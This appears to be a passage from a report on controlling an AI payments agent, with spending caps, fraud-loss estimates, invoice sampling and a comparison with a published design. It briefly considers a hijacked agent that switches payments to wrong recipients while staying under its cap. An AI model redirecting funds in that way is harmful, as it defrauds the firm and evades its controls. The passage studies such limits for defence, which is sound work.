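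If the thieves took the full $40,000 allowed by the daily cap, genuine invoices would start to wait, and somebody would probably ask why. On an ordinary day, they could take about $13,300 without delaying anyone else's payment, or about $280,000 over 21 working days. If nobody reacted, they could take up to $1.2 million in 30 days. The firm could reduce that to $670,000 by adding a 30-day cap at 1.2 times its usual spending on small invoices.

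Limiting the number of payments sometimes works better than limiting their total. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and may switch one of them to a backup recipient. A cap on the amount switched has to be at least 12, to allow for the largest payment. If the business wants the 12 switched, a hijacked agent could stay under that cap by sending the 12 to the old recipient and switching the three small payments instead, so that all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the agent may make only one switch, at most 16 units go to the wrong recipients.

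This wouldn't improve row 3. The agent makes about 67 payments on an ordinary day, so a limit on the number of payments would have to allow at least that many. At $1,000 each, 67 false invoices would cost $67,000, which is more than the $40,000 cap allows. The amounts are fixed in advance in the example from Zheng and colleagues, but someone who forges invoices can choose them.

Actual billing fraud is usually much slower than any of this. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyzed 2,402 cases of fraud by people inside organizations. Billing schemes, which include fake invoices, lasted a median of 14 months and cost a median of $90,000, or about $6,400 a month. That is about nine $700 invoices a month, too few to reach either daily cap. The sample includes only discovered frauds, so those still running may be slower.

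The agent is unlikely to notice such a fraud by itself. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, buying from a mix of honest and fraudulent suppliers. Every model paid some fraudulent suppliers, and the share of spending that went to them ranged from 0.12% to 20.11% across the models. Models often bought from them again. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were among two or more that a model made with the same supplier for the same item. Choosing suppliers is harder than checking invoices, but in both jobs the agent may never learn that the goods were defective or missing.

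According to ACFE, tips exposed 43% of the frauds it studied, and employees gave 55% of those tips. A firm that takes its clerks off small invoices therefore loses some of the people most likely to report a fake one.

The monthly sample of 50 small invoices can replace part of that protection. If every dollar has an equal chance of selection, a $700 invoice has about a 6% chance of being in the sample. With nine false invoices a month, the chance of selecting at least one is about 44% in the first month and over 80% within three. To detect a false invoice, the reviewer has to ask the person named on the delivery note whether the goods arrived, because the documents will match.

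### How a published example differs

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a similar schedule for an imaginary company, Acme Corp. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells the kind of system the paper describes, and they give no data on losses. Acme's finance director, Jane, may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She delegates a much smaller authority to a purchasing agent, which can't pass it on.

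| | Invoice firm | Acme Corp |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent may pay alone | Any existing supplier, if the documents match | Approved suppliers of cloud services |
| Limit per payment | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Cumulative limit | $40,000 a day | $25,000 a month |
| Most the agent could lose in a day | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Most it could lose in a 30-day month | $1.2 million | $25,000 |
| Second human approver | Above $50,000 | Above $25,000 |

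Acme's agent can make larger payments but far fewer of them. Five payments at its limit use up its $25,000 monthly budget, which suits an agent that pays a handful of cloud suppliers. The invoice firm would spend that amount before the end of the first day. The invoice firm's $1,000 limit would be a nuisance at Acme, where the routine invoice in the example is for $3,800.

Acme's monthly cap also works when nobody is watching, but the invoice firm's daily cap depends on staff reacting before the next $40,000 goes out.

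The invoice firm should consider lowering its threshold for a second approver to Acme's $25,000. That is still well above the break-even amount, and the change would add fewer than 130 reviews and less than $1,950 in costs a month.

In both designs, human approval of a large payment doesn't change the agent's own limit. When Acme's agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and a second approver can allow it, but the agent still can't make the next $6,000 payment alone. Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge the weakness that the false $700 invoice exposes. They say their system doesn't remove the risk that someone could deceive an authorized person about an invoice.

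### Ten times the volume

Suppose the firm grows to 20,000 invoices a month, with the same mix of sizes.

| Row | At 20,000 invoices a month | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each invoice costs as much to review as before | None |
| 2 | Existing suppliers may send more invoices, or there may be more suppliers | Raise the cap only if existing suppliers send more |
| 3 | Small invoices average $267,000 a day, so the agent reaches $40,000 by mid-morning | Raise the cap to about $400,000 |
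| 4 | 4,500 approvals take 750 hours a month | Five full-time managers, or a higher limit for the agent |
| 5 and 6 | The controller has 1,500 approvals, which take 250 hours | A second controller, or a higher limit for managers |
| 7 to 10 | More requests, with the same risk in each | More staff time, but the same rules |

The new cap in row 3 also raises the most the agent could lose in a day to $400,000. That is the same share of the firm's spending as before, but the firm can afford that loss only if its reserves have grown too.

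Raising the agent's limit to $10,000 would cut human approvals from 6,200 to 1,700. The $2,000 limit in row 2 would also have to rise, because a single $3,000 invoice would exceed it. The daily cap would need to be about $1.4 million to leave the same room for busy days. The firm would at least have better evidence for the decision, since it would get 300 invoices between $1,000 and $10,000 in two days instead of three weeks.

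Federal agencies had the same problem as their volume grew. GAO wrote that it had become "virtually impossible" for the responsible officials to review every invoice, so oversight generally shifted from individual payments to the systems that process them. If the firm did the same, its controller would spend less time on approvals and more on testing the external check and reading samples.

The new figures also have to reach the agent. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a company's policy required its purchasing department to review invoices above $25,000, but the agent's written procedure still said $50,000. The agent therefore let a $45,000 invoice through without that review. The supplier's record was also flagged for review, but the agent ignored the flag because the procedure didn't include checking for it. The firm can avoid this by generating the agent's instructions and the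 external check's rules from the same table.
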